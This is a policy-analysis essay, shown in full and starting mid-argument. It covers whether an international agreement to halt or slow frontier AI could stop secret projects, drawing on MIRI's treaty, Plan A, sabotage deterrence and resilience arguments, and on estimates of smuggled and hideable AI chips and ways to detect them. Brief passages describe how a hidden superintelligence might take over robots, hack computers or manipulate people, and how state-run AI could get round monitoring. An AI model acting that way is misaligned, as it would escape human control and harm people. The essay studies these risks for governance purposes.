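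MIRI replied that chips and expertise were scarce, and that the problem was "non-trivial" but similar to keeping weapons of mass destruction out of the wrong hands. It expected governments to discourage researchers from joining cartels, much as they disrupt terrorist recruitment.

In its discussion of cheating, MIRI distinguishes deterrence by punishment, which threatens penalties, from deterrence by denial, which makes an attempt unlikely to succeed. The threat of punishment adds little deterrence against a cartel, since governments already hunt its leaders, so the argument depends almost entirely on denial.

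A large cartel could afford a secret AI project. At 2025 prices, 10,000 H100s would cost about $300 million, plus the black-market premium and the cost of a building with enough power and cooling. But success at smuggling drugs doesn't show that a cartel could train a frontier model. A smuggler can lose many shipments and still make a profit, because each one is small and soon sold. A data centre has to stay in one place for months, and its owners have to secretly employ rare specialists there, most of whom could earn a good living legally.

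MIRI's reply therefore seems right for now. It will seem weaker if AI systems can supply the expertise that a cartel cannot recruit, because the coalition would then have to rely on denying the cartel chips. If a government shelters the cartel, the coalition faces the same difficulties as with any other hostile state.

### Could a regime work for a while?

The claim that nobody can prevent secret projects may mean that no regime could work even at first, because detection and response would take longer than breakout. Or it may mean only that no regime could work for long, because one that passed the timely-detection test at first would fail it as breakout time shrank.

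McGinnis's argument supported the stronger claim, and still would if anyone could train a dangerous system in a garage. Vinge's doesn't establish it, because a country with a strong motive to cheat may lack the means. The cartel example doesn't establish it either, at least while expertise is scarce. The most plausible case for the stronger claim is a great power that doubts the danger, hides enough chips before the agreement begins and is too strong for others to attack. Sanctions might come too late to stop such a state, and military threats might not be credible. But this argument applies to very few countries, and it depends on how many chips they could hide and how many they would need. Sotala and Yampolskiy also point out that governments have successfully regulated many technologies internationally, which counts against the idea that competition always defeats regulation.

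The weaker claim has better support, because falling hardware needs and automated research both make a regime less effective over time. Suppose a hidden project started on the day the regime began would need ten years to succeed, and other governments would take 27 months to find and stop it, as in the earlier example. If breakout time falls in proportion to the compute required, and that compute falls by a factor of three each year, the regime would begin to fail the test after about 16 months. If the yearly factor were 1.44, the regime would last about four years. Cutting detection and response to nine months would add only one year in the first case, but about three in the second. These numbers are invented, but the effect of slower progress suggests why MIRI wants to restrict research as well as chips.

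The historical examples in Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey also fit the weaker claim. The environmentalist Bill McKibben, who wanted to stop AI research, cited how China gave up seafaring in the 1400s and Japan gave up firearms in the 1600s. Sotala and Yampolskiy reply that China now has a navy and Japan fought in the Second World War.

MIRI accepts part of the weaker claim, since it warns that the longer governments wait, the harder it will be to prevent rogue research. But it does not need a permanent regime, because Scher and colleagues want the halt to last only until AI development can proceed without catastrophic risks. Nobody knows how many years that would take.

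## The view that some secrecy can be tolerated

A regime that only has to last for a limited time can miss some secret projects and still work, as long as none of them succeeds before the time is up. The AI Futures Project would try to ensure this by keeping hidden projects slow. Others would rely on the threat of sabotage, or on making society robust enough to cope with whatever a hidden project produces.

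### How Plan A would keep secret projects slow

The AI Futures Project calls the July 2026 scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* a recommendation, not a prediction. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote parts of the text, explains its logic in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026).

The United States and China don't trust each other, so their agreement has to work even if each expects the other to cheat. They start by taking joint control of new chips, which designers and factories may send only to licensed customers. They then look for the chips already in use, most of which are in data centres too large to hide, and trace many of the rest through customer records from firms such as Nvidia and TSMC. Nearly all the chips end up in declared data centres, where auditors from the other country check that the monitoring equipment works and that nobody has tampered with it. Alexander thinks this equipment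 would take one or two years to develop. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, put its initial cost at less than $10 billion, plus perhaps 0.1% to 1% of the cost of each new data centre.

MIRI's draft treaty would cap training well below today's frontier. Plan A instead lets AI advance up to a ceiling on capabilities that the two countries raise together. After a pause, companies train more capable models in the early 2030s and sell them worldwide. In the mid-2030s the countries stop raising the ceiling, at about the level of the best human experts, and have huge numbers of these AI systems work on making superintelligence safe.

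Most of the permitted progress comes from adding chips, while regulators hold back improvements in algorithms. One reason for this approach is that secret projects can copy a better algorithm but not a data centre.

A rising ceiling also makes a small lead less valuable. One of the authors argued, in a discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, that 100,000 hidden chips would give a country little strategic advantage under Plan A but might give it a large one after a full halt, because the hidden project could eventually overtake everyone else. A reader argued the opposite, saying that Plan A would fill the world with chips and robots that a superior hidden AI might take over, whereas after a full halt the AI would have to build its own factories, which other countries would notice and bomb. The author conceded that the answer wasn't obvious. His argument is also weaker for the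 late 2030s, when the ceiling stops rising and a hidden project could start to catch up.

### Why a hidden project might take more than a decade

A member of the Plan A team estimated, in a comment on Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* (2026), that even a well-prepared cheating state's secret project would have only about a thirtieth of the compute that the leading companies had before the agreement. The AI Futures Project's *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* gives the team's best guess that a tenth of the compute makes an intelligence explosion six times slower, with an 80% confidence interval of 3.5 to 8.

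If every tenfold cut has the same effect, a project with $1/r$ of the compute would need

$$T = T_0 \times 6^{\log_{10} r},$$

where $T_0$ is the time a leading company would have needed. For $r = 30$, the multiplier is about 14. An intelligence explosion that would have taken a leading company one year would take the hidden project 14 years, or between 6 and 22 years across the team's confidence interval. This is much simpler than the team's own model, but it agrees with Alexander's report that cheats would need "somewhere north of a decade".

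The result depends heavily on $T_0$. If a leading company could have finished in three months, the hidden project would need only three and a half years. How advanced AI is when the agreement starts also matters. In the scenario, the agreement starts about a year before AI systems can take over programming from people, and the authors would worry much more about secret projects if governments acted later.

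A secret project might save time by stealing the weights of a legal model, or by training its own model on the legal model's answers, a technique called distillation. Plan A would limit outgoing connections so severely that copying the weights over the network would take decades. It would also monitor inference to make it harder for a hidden project to use legal AI systems as researchers. The team isn't sure how well this would work. It wants better ways to limit what a cheat could gain from distillation, and its plan relies on governments eventually agreeing about whether they can prevent theft.

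Some readers were more worried about the discovery of a far more efficient algorithm. Plan A requires companies to publish their research, which gives them less reason to invest in it because competitors can use the results. But secret projects can use them too. According to one commenter, one of the plan's authors has accepted that any slowdown in algorithmic progress must come mainly from regulation rather than transparency.

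Another reader doubted that regulators could manage this. In his hypothetical example, an Indian company publishes a vague paper about a method for making its AI smoother to use, and academics suspect that the method also makes models smarter. By the time the small American regulator has investigated, European and American companies have copied the method, and nobody wants a diplomatic fight. He thought such a system could slow algorithmic progress by at most a factor of two.

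The team thinks that sudden breakthroughs that work with little compute are rare. For example, people have long thought about brain-like designs without success, and Plan A would not obviously make them more likely to succeed. This seems reasonable about human researchers, but it is less reassuring once millions of expert-level AI systems exist, even if monitors try to keep them away from this research.

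Overall, the team gives a secret project about a 10% chance of matching the best human experts before 2040 without anyone detecting it. A project that succeeded would not yet have superintelligence, and legal companies might have had comparable systems for several years.

### How many chips would stay hidden?

The plan's figures for hidden chips seem inconsistent. Alexander reports that governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips, leaving 1.5% unaccounted for. In the branch of the scenario where China cheats, its secret project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, which is only 0.25% of the world's total of about 200 million at the start of 2029.

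According to a reader's quotation in the comments on the AI Futures Project's list of open questions, the plan's Covert Project Supplement estimates that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (an 80% confidence interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The reader gave the median as 1.5 million H100-equivalents.

Part of the confusion is about whose chips the percentages refer to. Tom Davidson's critique, Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, puts China's share of the world's compute before the agreement at 8%, which would be about 16 million H100-equivalents. The estimates then compare as follows:

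| Estimate | Hidden H100-equivalents | Share of world total | Equivalent share of China's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom of the supplement's range | 200,000 | 0.1% | 1.3% |
| 1.5% of China's chips | 240,000 | 0.12% | 1.5% |
| Scenario branch where China cheats | 500,000 | 0.25% | 3% |
| Median | 1.5 million | 0.75% | 9% |
| Top of the supplement's range | 2.8 million | 1.4% | 18% |
| 1.5% of the world's chips | 3 million | 1.5% | 19% |

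If Alexander's 1.5% refers to the whole world, the figures are compatible, and his is close to the top of the supplement's range. The scenario's 500,000 is well within that range but only a third of the median. A member of the team pointed out that the median does not account for later detection, so a project that began with 1.5 million chips might not keep them.

But Alexander also writes that the United States could be confident of having at least 98.5% of China's chips under audit, which doesn't follow. If China hid 1.5 million chips from its own stock, it would be hiding about 9% of that stock. It could hide that many and still declare 98.5% of its own chips only if most of the hidden chips came from abroad.

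If a project with 500,000 chips has a thirtieth of a leading company's compute, one with 1.5 million has a tenth. By the simple formula above, the larger project would need six years instead of 14, and would finish well before 2040. But the hidden stock would shrink as chips failed, and one reader thought most would break after about five years of use.

The supplement's estimate also assumes that China starts diverting chips only one year before the agreement. A state that started earlier might hide more. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of about 660,000 H100-equivalents already smuggled into China by the end of 2025.

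Members of the team had different intuitions about secret projects while writing the plan, and they still have "substantial uncertainty". They think more research could improve their estimate considerably. They also hope for better detection methods, such as reliable lie detectors and ways to audit AI systems without exposing private data. In the scenario, these methods make governments very confident by 2040 that no secret project exists.

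### Would the agreement last?

The Plan A team thinks the agreement is more likely to fail for political reasons than because of a secret project. It gives about a 50% chance that the agreement will dissolve or become much weaker before 2040. The team also doubts that governments will adopt anything like the plan. Rodriguez and Cox give odds of 5% to 20%, while Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, cites individual authors' estimates of 3% to 15%. Friedman objects that a scenario meant to stress-test a policy can't simply assume the political change the policy depends on.

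A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog thought China much more likely to cheat than its authors did. He argued that China would gain from signing the agreement and cheating even if its secret project failed, because the agreement would slow America down. He seems right about the gain, but China would get it whether or not it cheated, and would lose it if the United States discovered the project and left the agreement. So slowing America is a good reason for China to sign, but doesn't by itself explain why it would risk a secret project.

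Alexander argues against waiting too long because the agreement could collapse. Arms-control agreements often fail within a few decades, and he notes that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. A longer slowdown also gives hidden projects more time. He therefore wants the agreement to produce safe superintelligence, or at least AI systems that people can trust to enforce the peace, within a decade or two.

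Davidson thinks Plan A would make a collapse much more dangerous. The world would have about 100 times as much computing capacity by 2033, and 10,000 times as much by 2040. If every tenfold increase made an intelligence explosion about five times faster, an explosion that would once have taken a year would take two weeks in 2033 (25 times faster) and less than a day in 2040 (around 600 times faster). Companies would also have a stock of published algorithms that regulators had forbidden them to use, and a cheat could start using these immediately.

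He calls the unused potential "dry tinder". It makes the timely-detection test harder to pass because a government could secretly redirect its declared data centres towards building superintelligence. Breakout time would fall from years to days or weeks, so detection and response together might have to happen within hours. A government that suspected its rival of planning this would be tempted to go first.

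Davidson's most extreme figures are probably too high. A commenter on *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* pointed out that some steps in research take a fixed amount of time. If an experiment takes a week to give a result, more chips won't speed it up. To fit a year of progress into a day, researchers would have to avoid almost every such delay. But the objection doesn't depend on such extreme speeds. If progress were only ten times faster, a year's work would take about five weeks, less time than governments often need to agree that somebody has broken a treaty.

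Plan A would deal with this by making the new data centres easy to destroy. The United States would put nearly all of its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would also need regular encrypted permission from the other country to keep running. If the agreement failed, each side would destroy the other's new data centres, and the race would resume with roughly the compute that existed before the agreement.

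Davidson doubts that this would work. A cheat with millions of expert-level AI systems might find a way round the monitoring, disable the shutdown mechanism in advance and send troops to defend its data centres. He is most concerned that the victim would not want to carry out the threat. If the United States cheated, China could destroy the American data centres, but it would expect to lose its own in return. To stop either side from rebuilding quickly, the two countries would also have to destroy each other's chip factories and robots, which by then might make up most of their economies. Meanwhile the cheat could have copied its best model to a safe place. The fear of retaliation that stops countries from launching nuclear attacks would here stop them from enforcing the agreement.

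Davidson suggests that governments freeze the number of chips and let algorithms improve slowly. If the agreement failed, there would be fewer chips to misuse. Governments could still add chips later if needed, whereas they would find it very hard to destroy valuable data centres already built. However, better algorithms would probably leak to secret projects. Governments could reduce this problem by favouring algorithms that only work well with large amounts of compute, but nobody knows how far that would help. He isn't sure which approach is safer, and Plan A considers a version based on limiting chips worth working out.

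The choice depends on whether secret projects or a collapse is the bigger danger. By the authors' own estimates, a collapse is about five times as likely as a secret project matching top experts undetected, which seems to favour Davidson's alternative. But that alternative would also make a secret project more likely to succeed, and nobody has estimated by how much.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

Plan A would use a treaty to create a threat of sabotage. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that such a threat already exists. They call it mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction that has deterred nuclear war. If one state seems close to dominating the others through superintelligence, or to losing control of it, its rivals will see a threat to their survival and disable the project. They might start with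 covert cyberattacks that spoil training runs and end by bombing data centres. Because each state knows this, it has less reason to race.

MAIM doesn't require a treaty, a complete register of chips, or trust between rivals. But Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest that governments could make it more stable by stating clearly what would provoke an attack, building data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people, and perhaps letting rivals inspect their projects.

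The obvious objection to MAIM is that nobody can sabotage a project without finding it. Spies have a good chance of learning what a large, well-known AI company is doing, since it has thousands of employees and data centres visible from above. A secret project would be much harder to observe. MAIM may also encourage secrecy, because a government that expects attacks on its visible data centres has a reason to hide some of its work.

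A supporter could reply that deterrence doesn't require certain discovery, as long as the cheat thinks that discovery is likely and that the consequences would be severe. In the discussion of Plan A, the reader who preferred a full halt thought there was a better than 70% chance that spies would uncover a project with 100,000 hidden chips, and that bombing would very likely follow. That estimate is a guess, but it suggests how severe the punishment would have to be.

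In the earlier calculation, a government that put the risk of losing control at 1% expected to gain from cheating if it had a 30% chance of success, as it would if spies found and stopped 70% of secret projects. On a scale where controlled superintelligence was worth 100, the punishment would have to rise from 20 to more than 38 to deter it. Destroying one secret data centre might not be punishment enough, since a state willing to build it has already accepted that it might lose the money. A wider war would be enough, but a rival might not be willing to start one.

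Rivals would also have to act on uncertain evidence. If they waited for proof, they might be too late to stop the superintelligence they feared, but an attack based on suspicion might hit an ordinary factory in a nuclear-armed country and could start a war. Governments have faced similar choices over nuclear programmes, with mixed results.

Even successful sabotage might only delay a project. Bombs destroy chips and buildings, but the researchers and copies of the weights and algorithms can survive elsewhere. The delay would still be useful against a large project that had lost most of its chips, but less so if better algorithms let the project restart with what remained. MAIM therefore seems most promising against large projects that rivals already know about. It adds a possible punishment for secret projects but doesn't make them easier to find.

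### Making society resilient

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, would rather not make safety depend on finding every dangerous project. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform society over decades, because people and organisations take a long time to learn to use a new technology, however quickly it improves.

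They criticise policies of non-proliferation, which try to keep powerful AI in the hands of a few approved developers. Such policies are hard to enforce because the necessary knowledge is widespread, the cost of reaching any given capability keeps falling, and countries would need to cooperate to an extraordinary degree. If governments did enforce them, a few companies or officials would hold a great deal of power. Society would also depend on a small number of AI systems, and a flaw in one could affect almost everybody.

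Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, which means preparing society to limit and recover from the damage AI causes. To deal with fraudulent emails, for example, they would improve the filters in email services and web browsers instead of trying to stop criminals from getting a model that writes well. Defenders can also use AI to find weaknesses in software before attackers do. These measures work regardless of who built the attacker's model, so it matters less whether the authorities knew about the project.

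Plan A shares some of these concerns. Kokotajlo thinks it would be terrible for a few executives or one president to control the most powerful AI systems, and wants other companies and countries to catch up with the leaders. The plan also includes a very large budget for defences against biological weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. But it would put two governments in charge of monitoring nearly all the world's AI chips, the kind of concentrated authority Narayanan and Kapoor want to avoid.

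In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander argues that governments would not need to monitor ordinary phones and computers, because training one frontier model would take about 5% to 10% of all those in the world, and nobody could enlist that many in secret. This is a good answer about personal devices, but it doesn't settle who would watch the two governments, and it works only while training needs so much compute. Alexander accepts that trustless agreements would become impossible once a university's computers could train a dangerous AI. He also thinks that stopping technology from reaching that point might require measures that seem authoritarian.

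The main reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that resilience takes time to build. Email filters improve because engineers see many attacks, most of them minor, and learn from each one. Alexander fears that AI could go from its present role to superintelligence in a year or two, too quickly for even a competent government to respond. If a secret project produced the first superintelligence, defenders might have no warning and no comparable system.

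Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that greater intelligence would turn into power so quickly. One reason to agree with them is that a hidden superintelligence might first have to build factories, which other countries would notice. But the need for factories would protect defenders much less if the world already had billions of robots, or if the AI could gain power by hacking computers and manipulating people.

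The disagreement is largely about how fast AI will progress and how soon its abilities will affect the physical world. Mowshowitz, who thinks superintelligence is probably coming soon, accepts that anyone who disagrees should oppose Plan A and anything like it. Neither side can settle the question in advance. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, Plan A would impose a great deal of unnecessary government control, but if they are wrong, society might discover too late that its defences were inadequate.

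Resilience would be most useful against a secret project that was slow and had no better AI than the people defending against it. Plan A is meant to keep secret projects slow and their AI no better than the defenders', so the two approaches could work together for as long as Plan A succeeds.

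## How many AI chips could be hidden

MIRI's treaty and Plan A both depend on governments finding nearly all the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's estimates imply that the world had roughly 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so a count that missed 1% would leave 220,000 unaccounted for. Chips already sold would be the hardest to trace.

### From the factory to the data centre

Several firms work on an AI chip before anyone can use it. A designer such as Nvidia lays out the circuits, and TSMC prints them onto silicon wafers with ASML's lithography machines, which project patterns of extreme ultraviolet light. A packaging plant then joins each processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply data fast enough to keep the processor running. Companies such as Supermicro build the chips into servers, which they sell to cloud companies, AI developers and resellers.

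AI chips are easier to track during production than after they are sold. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 factories that make cutting-edge AI chips. They think tracking lithography machines and other critical equipment would probably prevent covert production for years. But once servers leave the assembler, they may pass through distributors and rental companies in several countries, and nobody keeps a central register of where they end up.

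The main exception is still China's own production. Huawei designs the chips and SMIC, a Chinese manufacturer, makes them, but they are much weaker than Nvidia's. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports tighter export controls, quotes the former US official Chris McGuire, who says the best American chips are about five times as powerful as Huawei's best and expects the gap to reach seventeen times by 2027. Chinese developers have also preferred foreign chips. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, 2025), a study from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that only two of 22 notable Chinese models had been trained on Chinese chips.

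A secret project that used Huawei's chips would need more of them, and more electricity, to do the same work. But it would not have to smuggle them, and no foreign company would have a record of the sale. A government could also understate its factories' output, for example by recording good chips as defective, so MIRI wants inspectors to count the rejects. Until inspectors arrive, other countries can only estimate China's production.

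The United States may try to limit that production. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* describes a bill, the Match Act, that would make it harder for China to buy chip-making equipment and would require firms such as ASML to get American permission to service restricted machines in China. This would slow the growth of China's chip stock, but it wouldn't show how many chips China already had.

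### Tracking chips or searching for buildings

Governments could look for hidden data centres instead of following the chips. Scher and Thiergart think this would be less reliable, mainly because of distributed training. If a developer can train one model across 20 sites with 5,000 chips each, monitors have to be able to find sites with 5,000 chips, not just sites with 100,000. Splitting up the work makes training less efficient, but even if it added 30% to the cost, a government determined to cheat could easily pay.

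A site with 5,000 H100s needs about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. It would not stand out, because around 500 data centres already have a capacity above 10 MW. A state can also generate this much power away from the public grid. The US Navy, for example, has at least 100 reactors that each produce tens of megawatts of electricity or more.

Buildings are also a poor target because most data centres have nothing to do with AI, and inspectors would still have to look for AI chips inside them. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate from 2024 that work other than AI used more than 80% of the industry's electricity. If a treaty required inspections of every data centre above 5 MW, inspectors would ask to enter hundreds or thousands of them, including some that run classified government networks.

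Scher and Thiergart would still search for buildings as a second line of defence. They think this could work against sites with more than 50,000 chips and may be enough when a government is only checking its own companies. The main weakness of tracking chips is that it works best for chips made after tracking starts. For older chips, the most useful evidence comes from smuggling.

### How many chips have smugglers moved?

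The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers still moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate, the 660,000 mentioned earlier, is about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's.

Epoch reached this figure in two ways. It first listed every public allegation that someone had diverted chips from their declared buyers in 2024 and 2025. They cover about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two cases account for nearly 90% of that capacity. In the larger case, American prosecutors allege that Supermicro employees sold $2.5 billion of servers to a front company that sent many of them to China. Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026) adds that the smugglers allegedly used replica servers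 to fool inspectors.

The other case involves Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Bloomberg reported that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia's own inventory of Megaspeed's sites showed about 86,000. A chip register should reveal this sort of discrepancy, but the facts are in dispute. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that his company had "counted every one", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

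Epoch then had to guess what share of smuggling becomes known. It chose a median of 25% and a range from 10% to 80%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. This guess affects the result more than anything else in the calculation. If every allegation were true and the list covered 80% of the smuggling, the total would be about 350,000 H100-equivalents. If it covered 10%, the total would be 2.8 million.

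Epoch's other method starts with the sellers inside China. It multiplies the number of vendors, probably between 38 and 150 in 2024, by the number of chips each one sells in a year, which might be anywhere from about 200 to 12,000. It then adds an allowance for buyers who import chips without going through a vendor. Epoch averages the results of its two methods, and compares them with an earlier estimate by an analyst at ChinaTalk, a newsletter:

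| Estimate of chips smuggled by the end of 2025 | Median (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch, from diverted shipments | 530,000 | 180,000–1.6 million |
| Epoch, from sales inside China | 700,000 | 230,000–2.3 million |
| Epoch, combined | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |
| ChinaTalk | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |

The estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk and Epoch both borrowed from the model that Grunewald and Fist built for CNAS, and all the estimates rely on many of the same news reports. Grunewald and Fist simulated two smuggling routes, one in which shell companies re-export small batches of chips and another in which smugglers set up real cloud companies abroad, place large orders and pass on some of the chips. They estimated that about 140,000 chips reached China in 2024, though the number could have been anywhere from 10,000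 to several hundred thousand. As a rough check, they found 132 online listings for restricted chips in China, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s.

Investigators who rely only on official records find far fewer chips. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million in total, that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia on their way to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. That is enough for roughly 450 chips at $30,000 each. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips over about six months. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the problem. They show which routes smugglers use but give little idea of how many chips are smuggled in total.

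### From smuggled chips to hidden chips

Smugglers have faced weak enforcement. CNAS calculated that three reported smuggling cases made about $140 million in profit, more than double what the American agency responsible for export controls spent each year on enforcing them. Selling the chips is legal inside China, so smugglers only have to deceive officials in other countries. Under a treaty, the Chinese government would also have to search for unregistered chips, and the penalties would be much more severe. A strict regime should therefore lose a smaller share of new chips than export controls have.

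Smuggled chips aren't necessarily hidden. Chinese companies advertise them openly and run them in ordinary data centres. If China's government declared its chips honestly, inspectors could count most of the smuggled ones too.

A state that wanted to cheat could leave smuggled chips off the register more easily than most, because American sales records place them in some other country. The evidence from smuggling may also understate what a state could hide. Private smugglers have to buy from someone and make a profit, while a state could set aside chips that it made itself or bought legally before the treaty. A strict ban might also make smuggling more profitable for a time. The Financial Times reported that smugglers moved more than $1 billion worth of AI chips into China in the roughly three months after the United States restricted Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025.

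As mentioned earlier, the MIRI Technical Governance Team guessed in November 2025 that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape its treaty. That was between 0.05% and 2.3% of the world's stock at the time. Plan A assumes that governments could find 98.5% of chips. With the same stock, about 330,000 would still be missing, which is within MIRI's range.

Epoch's median for smuggled chips is above that range. MIRI's guess can still be right, but only if China declares many of the smuggled chips or inspectors find them. A government that fears superintelligence could reasonably be expected to declare some chips and to let inspectors find others, but one that signed the treaty in order to cheat would do very little of either.

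The number of hidden chips also depends on when the treaty starts. If the world's stock of chips doubled before then and the same share were hidden, there would be twice as many hidden chips. Stricter tracking of new chips in the meantime would reduce that share, even if governments had not yet agreed to limit AI.

### What a hidden site would give away

Colossus, a data centre that the AI company xAI built in Memphis, used about 300 MW for 200,000 chips, or 1.5 kW per chip including cooling. At that rate 10,000 chips need 15 MW and 500,000 need 750 MW, about three-quarters of the output of a large nuclear reactor. Newer chips do more work with the same electricity. Scher and Thiergart cite an improvement of about 1.6 times a year, which adds up to a factor of four over three years:

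| Hidden capacity (H100-equivalents) | Power with H100s | Power with chips three years newer | Cost of the H100s at 2025 prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.5 MW | 0.4 MW | $30 million |
| 10,000 | 15 MW | 4 MW | $300 million |
| 100,000 | 150 MW | 37 MW | $3 billion |
| 500,000 | 750 MW | 180 MW | $15 billion |

The newer chips would help only a project that acquired them. Chips hidden in 2025 will use as much power in 2030 as they do now.

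Satellites would be most useful against the larger sites. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) says that commercial satellites can already distinguish objects less than a metre across, so analysts might spot specialised cooling units or deliveries of computing equipment. Infrared cameras could detect a site's heat, which is difficult to mask. A 750 MW site would be very hard to miss, though analysts might mistake it for some other energy-intensive facility. At 15 MW, they would have to pick out one building from the hundreds of data centres and factories that use similar amounts of power. At 1.5 MW, there might be nothing unusual to see. Images can't show whether the computers inside a building use AI chips, so they would mainly help inspectors decide where to look.

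Power records have similar limits. Governments could get them from grid operators under a treaty, or through espionage without one. Analysts could then work out roughly how much computing a site does if they had a good estimate of the electricity reaching it. But Wasil and colleagues warn that coarse readings may reveal only large violations. A site with its own generator might not appear in the grid's records.

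It isn't clear how small a site intelligence services could find. Scher and Thiergart think a state could hide 5,000 chips in one place, while MIRI, in its later treaty proposal, judged that intelligence services could probably find a site with 10,000. Both could be right, especially since intelligence services also have informants and intercepted messages. Neither estimate has been tested against a government that was trying to hide an AI data centre.

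A state could divide 500,000 chips among 100 sites, so that each used only 7.5 MW. This would defeat most satellite searches, but the state would still have to obtain all the chips, along with servers, networking equipment and cooling for 100 buildings. Supplier records would therefore reveal more about a dispersed project than satellite photographs. Customs officers might notice that a country was importing more chips than its declared data centres could use, and banks could report unusually large payments.

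These records can expose fairly small deals. Epoch AI's list of allegations includes several involving between 1,600 and 10,000 chips. But the authorities often learned of the deals only after the chips were gone. The records would also be little help if a state had bought its chips legally or made them itself.

### Checking where a chip is

Chips could also help to prove their location. Many advanced chips contain a private key, a secret number that a chip can use to sign messages so that others know which chip sent them. To check a chip's location, a trusted server sends it a request and times the signed reply. A signal travels about 200 km through optical fibre in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of the request, the round trip is at most about 2,000 km and the chip is at most about 1,000 km away. A chip that answers a server in Singapore that quickly can't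 be in mainland China. A slow reply proves much less, because an ordinary network delay could have caused it.

The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* reports that developers have demonstrated a location check on H100s that can identify the country a chip is in without any change to the hardware. However, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that location checks would be unreliable on a large scale and could make chips easier to attack.

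Chips are harder to secure against a state. If someone extracted a chip's private key, another device could answer in its place. Scher and Thiergart think the most capable governments could probably extract keys from existing chips, and that more secure chips would take at least two years to develop. A separate security processor, sealed in the same tamper-proof enclosure as the AI chip, might take one or two years to develop and another year to produce and fit. Inspectors would have to find the older chips before fitting it to them.

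Even a secure location check has limited value if it only identifies the country. It could show that a chip had left Malaysia for China, but not that a chip had moved from a declared data centre in China to a secret one nearby. To detect the second move, the treaty partners would need trusted servers close to each data centre, or cameras and regular counts. A hidden chip could also stop replying. Inspectors would then know that something was wrong, but not where the chip had gone.

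Nvidia has software called Fleet Intelligence that estimates where its chips are. Customers could initially choose whether to install it, and Jacobs's *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* pointed out that smugglers would decline. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require the software at "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia also plans physical inspections after delivery, and that the software covers more than 100,000 chips. Those chips are probably no more than about 1% of the world's AI computing capacity. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that Nvidia has not said when the requirement will take effect.

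### The Chip Security Act

American law may soon require such checks more widely. As introduced in May 2025, the Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on exported AI chips (Office of Rep. Huizenga, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). In March 2026, the chip industry's trade association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, later said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment.

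The bill became weaker as it advanced. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), a later version, gives the department a year and lets it choose among several methods. The department could require timed location checks, or accept periodic audits or a trusted company's statement that all its chips are accounted for. It may keep a record of where each exported chip is and who uses it, but doesn't have to. The amendment doesn't direct it to require remote shut-off switches or hardware changes, and it may waive the rules if they would harm American competitiveness.

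By early December 2026 the bill was close to becoming law. Eastland reported that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. If it became law that month, the first requirements might not apply until December 2027. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that stronger requirements could take until the end of 2030. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, also objects that periodic inspections need not be random, so an owner might have time to move incriminating equipment before inspectors arrive.

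The Act would make smuggling harder but would do less to reveal a state's secret project. It covers exported American chips, but not those that stay in the United States or those that China makes for itself. A treaty between the two countries would need to cover both. The optional record might be the Act's most useful contribution, since treaty inspectors could compare it with what other countries declared. For this reason, Rehman wants Congress to make the record compulsory.

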